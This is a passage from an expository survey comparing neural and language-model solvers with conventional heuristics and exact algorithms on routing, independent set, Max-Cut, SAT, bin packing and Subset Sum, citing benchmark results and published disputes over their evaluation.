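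Divide-and-conquer methods avoid most of this computation by keeping each task at the size used in training. Suppose a solver has a rough tour of 10,000 cities and a network trained on 100. It can cut the tour into 100 stretches of 100 cities, enlarge each to fill a standard square, and use the network to reorder the cities between each stretch's two fixed ends. It keeps the new order wherever it shortens a stretch, then moves the cuts and repeats. Each attention layer needs about 100 × 100² = 1 million comparisons per round, instead of 100 million for the whole map, and a graphics processor can handle the stretches in parallel.

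Such rebuilding greatly reduces the gap, but slowly. On Ba and colleagues' uniform 1,000-city maps, 1,000 rounds reduced LEHD's gap from 3.1% to 0.73%, but the time to solve the whole set rose from under 2 minutes to 7.5 hours. For SIL, a network designed for large maps, rebuilding reduced the gap at 10,000 cities from 4.1% to 1.8% and raised the time from 6 minutes to more than 5 hours. Faster versions stop rebuilding sooner. In Zhang and Swoboda's comparison on 10,000-city maps, UDC took 1.9 seconds per map and left a gap of 4.1%, while GLOP took 4.7 seconds and left a gap of 4.9%.

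Dividing a map can also produce a poor tour even when every stretch is as short as possible, for instance because the tour passes through the same district twice. DRHG reduces this problem by choosing a region instead of a stretch. It removes the edges there and treats each intact piece of the tour as a single unit. The network then reconnects the pieces and the loose cities. Among the learned solvers that handled all 228 irregular maps, DRHG had the lowest average gap, at 1.7%, compared with 0.02% to 0.03% for LKH-3.

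### Capacitated vehicle routing

The CVRP is much harder for exact solvers than the TSP. Concorde has solved every TSP instance in the standard collection TSPLIB, the largest of which has 85,900 points. In the most widely used CVRP set, with 100 to 1,000 customers, only 61 of 100 instances have solutions that are proved optimal, according to CVRPLib's *Best Known Solution Challenge*. Heuristics are therefore the standard of comparison for the CVRP. HGS keeps a population of solutions, combines them and improves the results with local search. AILS-II repeatedly disturbs and improves a single solution.

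The table shows gaps to the best known solutions on Ba and colleagues' 110 CVRP instances, with the average time per instance in brackets. The two groups of larger instances contain only five and six instances.

| Solver | Under 1,000 customers | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGS | 0.29% (111 s) | 3.59% (1,428 s) | 7.86% (6,926 s) |
| AILS-II | 0.57% (134 s) | 1.58% (1,388 s) | 1.58% (5,646 s) |
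| GFACS, learned scores with ant colony and local search | 2.60% (406 s) | 7.65% (14,885 s), 4 of 5 solved | None solved |
| ReLD, a single pass | 4.10% (0.4 s) | 10.22% (5 s) | 11.27% (29 s), 3 of 6 solved |
| SIL with 1,000 rounds of rebuilding | 21.38% (1,308 s) | 8.28% (3,472 s) | 7.40% (4,252 s) |
| Nearest customer | 21.17% (0.03 s) | 15.18% (1 s) | 11.80% (15 s) |

On the largest instances, SIL beats HGS in less time, but AILS-II has a gap less than a quarter as large. A paper that used only HGS as its baseline could still report that a neural network had overtaken the leading heuristic. Ba and colleagues observe that papers on learned solvers rarely include AILS-II and often compare against conventional methods that specialists no longer consider the strongest, or run them with unsuitable settings.

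Much of GFACS's performance comes from conventional local search. When Ba and colleagues skipped local search in the last round and returned that round's best solution, the gap on the smaller instances rose from 2.6% to 36.8%.

### Large batches and the cost of training

Learned solvers do best on large batches of similar, moderately sized instances, when the user doesn't need a proof. A graphics processor can work on many instances at once. GenSCO solved Ba and colleagues' 100-city set in less than a fifth of the time LKH-3 took, with tours 0.0003% longer on average. On CVRP instances with fewer than 1,000 customers, ReLD returned routes in 0.4 seconds, compared with almost two minutes for HGS. ReLD's routes were about 4% longer, which may be acceptable for a quick cost estimate but is expensive for a fleet that drives them.

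These times exclude training. Weissman and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run for 50 cities took the equivalent of 24 days on one V100 graphics processor, and preliminary experiments and tuning brought the total to several months. Supervised networks also need solved examples. Each network in the decoder study trained on about 61 million 100-city maps. Solving them all with Concorde would take about 150 days on one processor, at the 0.21 seconds per map that Min and Gomes measured. Researchers can avoid repeating this work by sharing solved examples, and Weissman and colleagues have published the 128 million optimal tours they computed.

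Training a network saves time overall only if the network then solves enough instances. If it saves 0.21 seconds per instance, it has to solve about 10 million to make up for 24 days of training, which would take 27 years for a firm that plans 1,000 routes a day. The saving per instance is much larger at 1,000 cities, where TRM4CO is about 183 seconds faster than the listed time for Concorde. Solving TRM4CO's 64,000 training maps at Concorde's speed would take 139 days of processor time. The network would make up that time after about 66,000 new maps, not counting its own training. The saving is much smaller compared with LKH-3, which doesn't prove that its solutions are optimal, so the network would have to solve correspondingly more maps to make up the time.

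## Graph and satisfiability problems as instances grow

A GNN passes information only along edges, so on a sparse graph, where each vertex has few neighbours, its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of vertices. GNNs can therefore process graphs with a million vertices, while many routing networks struggle with 10,000 cities. Researchers have publicly disputed how good the solutions are at that size, mainly for the maximum independent set problem (MIS).

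### A dispute over greedy algorithms

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, trained a new two-layer GNN on each graph, so training is itself the search for a solution. Every vertex starts with random numbers. Training then takes up to 100,000 steps to lower the maximum independent set (MIS) loss −Σ pᵢ + β Σ pᵢpⱼ, where pᵢ is the network's score for vertex i, the second sum runs over edges, and β = 2. The program then rounds each score to 0 or 1 and removes one endpoint of any edge that has both endpoints in the set.

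Schuetz and colleagues tested their neural network on the maximum independent set problem, using random regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number d of neighbours. On graphs with up to a million vertices, the independent sets it found contained about 41.6% of the vertices for d = 3 and 33.8% for d = 5. The largest possible sets in such graphs provably contain at most 45.5% and 38.4% of the vertices. Schuetz and colleagues concluded that their network matches or beats existing solvers, but they compared it with only one conventional algorithm for this problem. That algorithm's running time grew as n^2.9, where n is the number of vertices, and they ran it on graphs with at most about 500 vertices.

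Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared the published results with a much simpler method, degree-based greedy. It repeatedly picks a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours, adds it to the set, and deletes it and its neighbours from the graph. For d = 5, its sets were 6% larger than the network's. On a million vertices, the greedy method running on a laptop was more than 10,000 times as fast as the network.

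| Method | Share of the upper bound, d = 3 | Share of the upper bound, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GNN | 91% | 88% |
| Degree-based greedy | About 95% | About 93% |
| Simulated annealing or parallel tempering | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Largest set, as physicists estimate it | 99.0% | 98.7% |

Simulated annealing and parallel tempering, which change a solution at random and sometimes accept a worse one, come so close to the estimated optimum that Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi consider these graphs too easy to serve as a benchmark. They proposed random regular graphs with degree above 16, where the large independent sets split into separate clusters and a search can get stuck in one of them.

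The developers responded in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, 2023). With a different GNN layer and β = 10, they reached 94.7% for d = 3, matching greedy, but still trailed it for d = 5. They also traced the slow running time to an inefficient check for edges inside the set. With a better check, total time grew as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for greedy. They argued that sparse regular graphs favour greedy algorithms and are unlike real networks, which often have a few vertices with very many neighbours.

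The improved network only matches the simplest serious competitor, and only for d = 3. Its slower growth in running time is also less useful than it sounds. If greedy were still 100 times as fast at a million vertices, and running times grew as n^0.8 for the network and n^1.15 for greedy, the network would catch up only on graphs about 500,000 times larger. Growth of n^0.8 cannot continue that far, because reading a sparse graph takes time proportional to n. The objection that the graphs are unrealistic is stronger, and more kinds of graph should be tested.

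### Unrealized Expectations

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) ran such tests with newer solvers in *Unrealized Expectations*. They varied the size and density of two kinds of random graph, one with edges placed uniformly and one with highly connected hubs. They also used a family of deliberately hard graphs and two collections of real-world networks. They trained the learned solvers for each setting on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs, which should suit a neural network well.

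The main conventional solver was ReduMIS, a version of the program KaMIS that alternates between greedy construction, local search and reduction rules that shrink the graph. It ran on one CPU thread for at most 24 hours, while the learned solvers had 96 hours on A100 GPUs, including training. Each row of the table gives the average size of the independent set on eight uniform random graphs.

| Vertices, average neighbours | Degree greedy | ReduMIS | Learning What to Defer | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
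|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 |
| 1,000, 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 |
| 3,000, 30 | 451.9 | 493.1 | 473.3 | 449.0 | 413.4 |
| 3,000, 100 | 183.6 | 201.5 | 190.8 | 184.0 | 171.4 |
| 10,000, 100 | 613.8 | 670.9 | – | – | – |

Learning What to Defer, the oldest learned solver in the test, was generally the best of them on uniform graphs. LTFT, a network that picks one vertex at a time, performed close to the greedy algorithm. The diffusion model DIFUSCO performed well below the greedy algorithm as the graphs became larger and denser. None of the learned solvers could be trained within the limits on graphs with more than 3,000 vertices, while ReduMIS handled graphs with a million. iSCO, the method that came closest to ReduMIS, involves no learning and samples solutions at random on a graphics processor.

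On the larger of the deliberately hard graphs, every learned solver did worse than greedy. On the real networks, nearly all methods, including greedy, found sets of about the same size, so those graphs were too easy to separate good solvers from poor ones. The study left out very large, very sparse random graphs. Learning What to Defer had reported beating KaMIS on these graphs, but Böther and colleagues, who ran the random-score ablation, found the two roughly equal.

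Wu and colleagues compared the solvers' choices with those of the greedy algorithm to see why some solvers did no better. LTFT had largely learned the greedy rule of picking a vertex with the lowest available degree. It did so in more than 85% of its steps on most uniform graphs with an average of at least 30 neighbours per vertex.

Other solvers return a whole set at once, so Wu and colleagues ordered the vertices afterwards. They repeatedly took the vertex of the finished set with the fewest remaining neighbours, deleted it and its neighbours, and recorded whether the greedy algorithm could have made the same choice. The best solvers often departed from the greedy algorithm in the first third of this order and mostly agreed with it later. DIFUSCO rarely agreed with it at any stage. Adding local search raised DIFUSCO's average set size on graphs with 3,000 vertices and 30 neighbours per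 vertex from 413 to 443, still below the greedy algorithm's average. Wu and colleagues suggest letting a network choose a few vertices at the start and leaving the rest to the greedy algorithm.

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between learned and conventional solvers on MIS benchmarks with up to 8 million vertices. Their hard MIS set contains graphs of only 1,150 to 4,000 vertices, many of them derived from SAT formulas, so size alone does not make an instance hard.

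### The overlap gap

A theorem about greedy algorithms may explain part of this pattern. In a random graph with n vertices and an average of d neighbours per vertex, a greedy algorithm can build an independent set by repeatedly picking a random available vertex and removing its neighbours. When a share y of the vertices is still available, each pick uses up one vertex and removes about dy neighbours. Starting from y = 1, no vertices are left after about n · ln(d + 1)/d picks. For large d, the largest independent set has about 2n · ln(d)/d vertices, so the greedy algorithm finds one about half that size. No known polynomial-time algorithm does better by a fixed factor as d grows.

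Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, proved that no GNN with a fixed number of layers does better either. The proof uses the overlap gap property. Take any two independent sets that each have more than about 85% of the maximum size. For large d, they almost certainly share either many vertices or few, with nothing in between. Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan had used this in 2017 to limit local algorithms, which decide about each vertex from its surroundings within R steps. A GNN with R layers is such an algorithm, whatever its weights. The argument runs roughly as follows:

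1. In a large random regular graph, almost all vertices have identical surroundings out to R steps, so the network needs random numbers at the vertices to tell them apart. Run it with one list of random numbers and call the result A.
2. Run it again with an unrelated list. The two results share few vertices. If each contains 5% of all vertices, they have about 0.25% in common.
3. Change the first list into the second, one vertex at a time. Each change affects only decisions within R steps, so the overlap with A shrinks from 5% to 0.25% in tiny steps.
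4. All the sets along the way have about the same size. If that size were above 85% of the maximum, the overlap would have to jump across the gap, which tiny steps cannot do.

Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág later lowered the limit from 85% to one half by comparing more than two sets at once.

*Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) proves related limits for other algorithms, namely shallow Boolean circuits, low-degree polynomials and Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. According to *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), such proofs typically show that an algorithm is stable, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. An overlap gap doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm, because an unstable algorithm can cross the gap. For example, Gaussian elimination takes only polynomial time to solve random systems of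 equations that specify whether sums are odd or even, although these systems have an overlap gap.

Gamarnik's theorem covers any number of layers that does not grow with the graph. On a given graph, however, the locality argument can stop applying at a modest depth. In a random graph with a million vertices, each with 20 neighbours, most pairs of vertices are only about five steps apart, so a few more layers let information from nearly the whole graph reach every vertex. This does not guarantee that the network can use the information to find larger sets. OptGNN's guarantee for Max-Cut needs a number of layers that grows with the graph.

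The argument also assumes that the network's rules do not depend on the particular graph, since a rule tailored to each vertex could contain the answer. Schuetz and colleagues train their network's weights on the graph itself, using information from the whole graph. Gamarnik applies the theorem to their two-layer network, but it is less clear that the theorem covers the whole procedure, including the training.

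The limit of one half is of little use at practical densities. For a graph with 10,000 vertices and an average of 100 neighbours, 2n · ln(d)/d puts the largest independent set at 921 vertices. A more precise formula, which Alan Frieze proved in 1990, subtracts terms that matter at this density and gives about 677. ReduMIS found 671, and degree-based greedy found 614, about 91% of Frieze's estimate. Wu and colleagues note that one proof about this barrier assumes an average of more than e²⁰ neighbours, or about 485 million. Gamarnik accepts that nobody has established the gap for small d, and that a more sophisticated GNN might beat degree-based greedy there.

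Some networks let unconnected parts of a graph affect each other's results when they should not. Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, tested whether DIFUSCO treats unconnected graphs independently when they form a single input. A largest independent set of the combined graph consists of a largest independent set from each part, but DIFUSCO broke the corresponding consistency rule in 35.6% of draws. Rescaling the network's values separately within each connected part removed the violations, which suggests that averages over the whole input had let one part influence the other.

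### Max-Cut and tabu search

Schuetz and colleagues also tested their method on seven standard Max-Cut instances and reported results typically within about 1% of the best known, measuring the shortfall as a percentage of all edges. As a percentage of the best known cut, the shortfall is 1.0% to 2.0%. On one graph the network cut 5,918 of the 6,000 edges, though a program can find a split that cuts all of them by giving neighbours alternating colours.

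Stefan Boettcher showed in a separate comment that greedy methods also beat the network on sparse Max-Cut instances. *Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, 2023), by the network's developers, cites their results on graph colouring, where a related network had beaten greedy algorithms on dense graphs.

*A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2024) made a wider comparison. Its main conventional baseline is tabu search, a simple form of local search. If the six vertices of a ring are assigned, in order, to groups A, A, B, B, A and B, the split cuts four edges, and moving any single vertex to the other group doesn't enlarge the cut. Reversible greedy, which only makes moves that improve the cut, stops there. Tabu search makes the best available move even if the cut doesn't grow, then forbids moving that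 vertex back for a while. It can move the second vertex, which keeps the cut at four, and then the third, which brings it to all six edges.

Nath and Kuhnle trained each network on 4,000 random graphs. Most methods, including tabu search, ran from 50 random starts with the same number of search steps. The table shows the average cut as a percentage of the best known cut for three kinds of graph with 800 vertices. In the weighted graphs, some edges have negative weights.

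| Method | Graphs with hubs, unweighted | Uniform random, weighted | Small-world, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward greedy | 93.8% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| S2V-DQN, forward greedy with a GNN | 95.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Reversible greedy | 95.2% | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| LS-DQN, reversible greedy with a GNN | 98.3% | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Tabu search | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| ECO-DQN, local search with a GNN | 99.1% | 98.4% | 96.1% |
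| SoftTabu, ECO-DQN without the GNN | 99.3% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| ANYCSP, a GNN that can change every vertex at once | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Adding a GNN clearly improves both greedy methods, but tabu search outperforms the improved versions. ECO-DQN receives seven facts about each vertex. Tabu search uses two of them: how much moving the vertex would change the cut, and how long ago it last moved. Nath and Kuhnle kept only these two and replaced the GNN with linear regression. The resulting solver, SoftTabu, did about as well as ECO-DQN.

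The learned solver ANYCSP matched or beat tabu search on every kind of graph in the benchmark, and it still performed well on kinds it had not trained on. After training on grid-like graphs, S2V-DQN, LS-DQN and ECO-DQN sometimes found cuts with less than 25% of the best known value on other kinds. However, ANYCSP was the slowest method and used the most memory, while the conventional heuristics were about ten times as fast or more. The largest graphs in the benchmark have 2,000 vertices, so it does not show whether ANYCSP would keep its lead on much larger ones.

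Max-Cut may also be easier than MIS on random graphs. Gamarnik notes that ordinary sparse random graphs probably have no overlap gap for Max-Cut, and that a message-passing algorithm gets close to the optimum on them. A gap does appear in a version of the problem where each constraint joins an even number of vertices, with a minimum of four.

### NeuroSAT

The best-known network for SAT is NeuroSAT, which Daniel Selsam and co-authors presented in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2019). It represents a formula as a graph with a vertex for each literal and clause, and an edge between each clause and the literals it contains. In each round, clauses receive vectors from their literals, and literals receive vectors from their clauses and their own negations. After 26 rounds in training, the network computes a numerical vote for each literal and uses the average to predict "satisfiable"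 or "unsatisfiable".

The training formulas come in pairs. A generator adds random clauses until an exact solver finds the formula unsatisfiable. Changing one literal in the last clause then makes it satisfiable again. The two formulas are otherwise identical, so the network cannot tell them apart by counting clauses or variables.

NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Its training data included no satisfying assignments, but its vectors for the literals often formed two clusters, and setting the literals in one cluster to true satisfied 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Selsam and co-authors concluded that the network searches for a satisfying assignment and outputs "unsatisfiable" when it has not found one.

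Anyone can check a learned solver's assignment against the formula, but its "unsatisfiable" answers come with no proof. Running it for more rounds can replace some wrong "unsatisfiable" answers with satisfying assignments, but cannot confirm the correct ones. A user who needs certainty that a formula is unsatisfiable has to run a clause-learning solver that writes a proof.

NeuroSAT was also less accurate on larger formulas in the tests described earlier. Training on larger formulas would help only up to a point, because the correct labels come from an exact solver. Geisler and colleagues point out that the running time of such a solver grows exponentially or worse, which makes exact labels for large instances infeasible to compute.

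### The hardest random formulas

The difficulty of random 3-SAT can be controlled by changing the ratio of clauses to variables. A generator draws m clauses, each with three of the n variables, and negates each variable with probability one half. When m/n is small, almost every formula is satisfiable, and solvers usually find an assignment quickly. Near m/n = 4.27, formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable, and this change becomes sharper as n grows. Complete solvers typically take longest near this ratio, because they must often fix many variables before they reach a contradiction. When m/n is much larger, contradictions appear early in the search.

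The average number of solutions overestimates the ratio of clauses to variables at which random 3-SAT formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. A fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments on average. This falls below 1 only when m/n passes 5.19. At m/n = 4.27 and n = 100, roughly half of the formulas have no solution, but the average is still about 200,000 because a minority of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. Near the peak in difficulty, overall statistics such as m/n are therefore of little use to a network, which is one reason researchers also use these formulas to test language models.

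Random formulas are hard for clause learning as well. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that unsatisfiable random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. Modern clause-learning solvers can solve some industrial formulas with millions of variables, but random unsatisfiable ones near the peak become impractical at several hundred. At NeuroSAT's sizes, a clause-learning solver is clearly better. Its answers are always correct, and it typically settles a random formula with 100 variables in well under a second.

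For satisfiable random formulas, the stronger conventional methods are often local searches. WalkSAT, from the early 1990s, repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its variables. RLSAT, a learned local search from 2019, at first appeared to match it. Nath and Kuhnle report that the ANYCSP paper later showed that WalkSAT easily beats RLSAT on hard instances.

In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), including Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, followed up on the call for harder tests with a public benchmark of random constraint satisfaction problems. They found that conventional algorithms still do better than GNNs. Random formulas have little of the structure that a network could learn from a firm's own instances, so this result does not settle how well learned solvers would do on industrial formulas.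 For industrial formulas, the most promising role for a network so far is to guide a clause-learning solver, whose proofs remain valid under that guidance.

### When a neural replacement makes sense

*Neural Approximation Is Rarely Justified for Hard Combinatorial Problems*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), generalizes from results like these. It argues that networks rarely offer a compelling advantage in speed or solution quality, so neither should be the main reason for replacing a conventional solver with a network. It allows two exceptions.

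A network can help when the larger system has a requirement such as fast retrieval. Suppose a chemist wants every molecule in a database of 100 million that contains a given pattern of atoms. Testing for the pattern is NP-hard in general, and an exact program would have to test every molecule. A network can turn each molecule into a vector in advance, and an index can then quickly find a shortlist of the most promising molecules. An exact program still has to check the shortlist, and the search may miss molecules that the index ranks too low.

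The other exception is a solver inside a larger network that has to be trained as a whole. A conventional solver, like the oracles of Soleymani and colleagues, provides no useful gradient for training, whereas a neural network provides a smooth approximation.

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Must Explain When Neuralization Adds Value* defends research on networks that imitate algorithms, but similarly argues that its supporters must say when turning an algorithm into a network is worthwhile.

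The evidence on MIS and SAT fits the first paper's claim well. On Max-Cut, ANYCSP is an exception in solution quality but not in speed. The strongest recent counter-evidence is from routing with hard time windows, where the two-network solver CaR failed less often than LKH-3 and took minutes instead of more than a day. However, this result covers only one random distribution, and other researchers found LKH-3 unreliable on such problems. A test against HGS on the same instances would be more convincing. SHSP's good results on auctions do not contradict the paper, because SHSP uses Gurobi for much of the solving.

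## Language models as solvers and as authors of algorithms

Researchers trained most of the networks described so far for one problem or a small family of problems. General-purpose language models can also work on NP-hard problems. A model can reason to an answer for one instance, or write a program to run on many instances. It can also write an algorithm and a proof of how it behaves on every instance.

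### Reasoning through one instance

*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) presents a test that generates instances of 25 NP-complete problems at adjustable levels of difficulty, so it can be made harder as models improve. A program checks whether each answer is valid. At the hardest levels, every model scored below 10%. The strongest models were DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1 led on 7 of 12 problems. The models typically failed by building on an unchecked assumption, miscalculating or repeating the same reasoning.

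Those models are several generations old as of December 2026, so their scores don't show where current models fail. The low scores at the highest difficulty levels are also partly due to the test's design, because testers can raise the difficulty until any model fails. The problem size at which a model's accuracy starts to drop is more informative.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) tested language models on random 3-SAT formulas, which suit this purpose because the models cannot have seen them in training. These formulas are hardest near 4.27 clauses per variable, and accuracy fell clearly near that ratio for all the models in the study. Only DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having learned to search for a solution.

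Long searches are difficult for a model that writes out every step, because small error rates compound. If each step is correct with probability 99.9% and the model repairs no errors, a search of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a search of 10,000 steps almost never does. This calculation is too pessimistic because models can notice and repair some of their errors, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

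As with NeuroSAT, the user can quickly check a satisfying assignment, but not an answer of "unsatisfiable" without a proof.

A model that can run code can do better by translating the problem into a form that an exact solver accepts. *Advances in LLM-Assisted Combinatorial Optimization* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists mathematical programming as one of the three main ways of using language models in this field, along with heuristics and direct solution by the model. The solver's guarantee applies to the problem as the model wrote it, which may not be the problem the user meant. Suppose the user of the earlier knapsack adds that item A is useless without item C. The correct constraint is x_A ≤ x_C, and the best packing is still B and C, worth 220. If the model writes the constraint backwards, as x_C ≤ x_A, it forbids packing C without A. The solver then correctly proves that 180 is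 optimal for the miswritten problem.

### Evolving a rule for packing bins

A program written by a language model can solve many instances without further help from the model. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), produces such programs by trial and error. One of its test problems was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Finding the minimum is NP-hard even when all the sizes are known in advance.

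People write the main program, which keeps track of the bins. The language model writes only a short function that gives each bin a score for the next item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** FunSearch shows the language model a few of the better functions found so far, and the model writes a new one.
2. **Run.** The program packs a set of training instances with the new function.
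3. **Score.** FunSearch discards functions that crash, take too long or produce invalid packings, and scores the rest by the number of bins they use.
4. **Keep.** It stores the new function with its score. Several separate populations evolve side by side, and from time to time the best functions of the stronger populations replace the weaker ones.

This can take about a million proposals. The language model can be wrong most of the time, because running the code filters out its failures.

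The usual baseline is best fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. On lists of 5,000 items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a lower bound on the minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.68% more. With 100,000 items, the figures were 3.79% and 0.03%. On a standard set with 120 items per instance and evenly spread sizes, the improvement was much smaller, from 5.81% to 5.30%.

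The evolved rules put an item into the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise they usually choose a bin with more space, which avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. A simplified version fills a bin exactly if possible, otherwise uses the open bin with the most room, and starts a new bin only if no open bin has room. The table shows both rules applied to bins of capacity 10.

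| Next item | Space left with best fit | Space left with the simplified rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 4, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 8 | 0, 0 |

Best fit uses three bins and the simplified rule uses two. But if the last two items have sizes 5 and 1 instead of 4 and 2, best fit fills two bins exactly and the simplified rule uses a third. So which rule scores better depends on the items in the test.

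### What the score leaves open

For any list of items, best fit uses at most 1.7 times the minimum number of bins. No such bound for an evolved rule can be established from FunSearch's scores, because they are averages over test instances and have the same limits as the averages for trained networks.

In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), Sim, Renau and Hart compared bin-packing heuristics written by language models with older ones on a wide range of benchmarks. Most of the new heuristics did not generalise well, while simple existing rules did. The researchers suggest weighing the benefit of these specialised heuristics against the considerable cost of producing them.

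An advantage of a short program over a network with millions of weights is that people can read it and sometimes prove something about it. The simplified rule starts a new bin only when the next item fits in no open bin. The first item in any later bin was therefore too large for the space left in each earlier bin, and bins only get fuller. So any two bins together hold more than one bin's capacity. If the rule uses k bins, for k of at least 2, the items together fill more than k/2 bins, so every packing needs more than k/2 bins. The rule therefore always uses less than twice the minimum.

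The proof uses only the line of the rule about when to open a new bin. It would not cover an evolved function that sometimes puts an item in an empty bin when an open one has room. Someone has to read the code to find out whether a function does this, and for longer programs there may be no short argument.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, which works on longer programs. It edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. One of its results was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. This task is also a kind of online bin packing, but each job has two sizes, processor time and memory. A machine that runs out of memory wastes its remaining processor time. The new rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The engineers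 preferred it to a trained network partly because code is easier to read, debug and predict.

### SAT solvers and programming contests

SAT solvers are far longer than bin-packing rules, and in 2024 language models could not write a competitive solver from scratch. *AutoSAT* (2024) reports that the models produced programs of under 1,000 tokens, while even EasySAT, a very small clause-learning solver, takes more than 5,000. It was more practical to have a model change parts of an existing solver, which is how *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) improved the score of the widely used solver Z3 by 11%.

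That score, PAR-2, is the average running time, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. A few formulas can change it a lot. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that solves 90 of 100 formulas in 100 seconds each has a PAR-2 score of 1,090. Solving one more formula in the same time lowers the score by 9%, to 991.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) went further with SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents edit an entire solver. In each cycle, the agents study the earlier changes, running times and failures, write a plan, and change the code. The system then tests the new version and discards it if it breaks the rules. The rules also include some basic knowledge about SAT, so the agents do not have to start as experts. SATLUTION began with solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, and its evolved versions beat the human-designed winners of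 the 2025 competition. The 2025 result is better evidence than a high score on the 2024 formulas, because those formulas were also used to guide the evolution.

A faster solver written this way may still contain an error. Unlike a network that only picks the next variable, agents that can edit the whole solver could break the part that derives new clauses. Tests catch such an error only if one of the test formulas triggers it, so the user still needs a separate program to check each assignment or DRAT proof.

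Language models have also done well in timed contests for writing heuristics. In July 2025, an OpenAI system came second in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. In December 2025, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against about 800 entrants. AtCoder normally tells entrants exactly how it generates the test instances, so they can fit their programs to them. The win shows that the agent can write a strong heuristic for a known source of instances within hours, which is close to what a delivery firm might want. The contest doesn't test how the program would behave on instances from other sources.

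### A faster exact algorithm for Subset Sum

OpenAI's October 2026 collection of mathematical results included algorithms whose stated bounds hold for every instance. One solves Subset Sum in O(2^(0.49n)) time. Subset Sum is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a given target. If the numbers are small, a table of all reachable sums solves it quickly, so the exponential bounds matter mainly for numbers with many digits.

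Trying all subsets of n numbers takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1974, Horowitz and Sahni found a much faster method, called meet in the middle, which splits the numbers into two halves and lists the subset sums of each. For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target is 17. The first two numbers have the subset sums 0, 3, 5 and 8, and the last two have 0, 8, 14 and 22. The method sorts both lists and searches for a sum from each that together make 17, in this case 3 and 14. For 50 numbers, each list has 2^(n/2) entries, or about 34 million, compared with about 10¹⁵ subsets.

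Nobody improved this worst-case bound for almost fifty years, until Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) reduced it by a factor of slightly more than √n in *Subset Sum in Time 2^{n/2}/poly(n)*. In July 2026, *Faster Exact Algorithms for Equal-Subset-Sum* still described whether the exponent can be reduced as a long-standing open question. For random instances, researchers had already reached about 2^(0.283n).

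Ye and Li (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, independently found another algorithm with an exponent below n/2, using a different approach from OpenAI's. It lowers the exponent by only about n/450,000, but the paper explains clearly how an algorithm can get below the old n/2 barrier.

Ye and Li allow each solution to be split into two parts in many ways, whereas meet in the middle allows only one. They write a solution as a list c, with a 1 for each chosen number and a 0 for the rest, and split it as c = a + b. In the first third of the list, the entries of a are 0 or 1, and those of b are −1, 0 or 1. A 0 in c can then come from 0 + 0 or 1 + (−1), and a 1 from 0 + 1 or 1 + 0. These two options at each of n/3 positions give every solution 2^(n/3) representations, and the algorithm needs to find only one.

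The algorithm can therefore discard most candidates. It picks a random prime and a random remainder r, and keeps only lists a whose sum leaves remainder r when divided by the prime. For b, it keeps the lists whose sum leaves the remainder needed to reach the target. If the representations have many different sums, at least one representation is likely to survive after enough repetitions.

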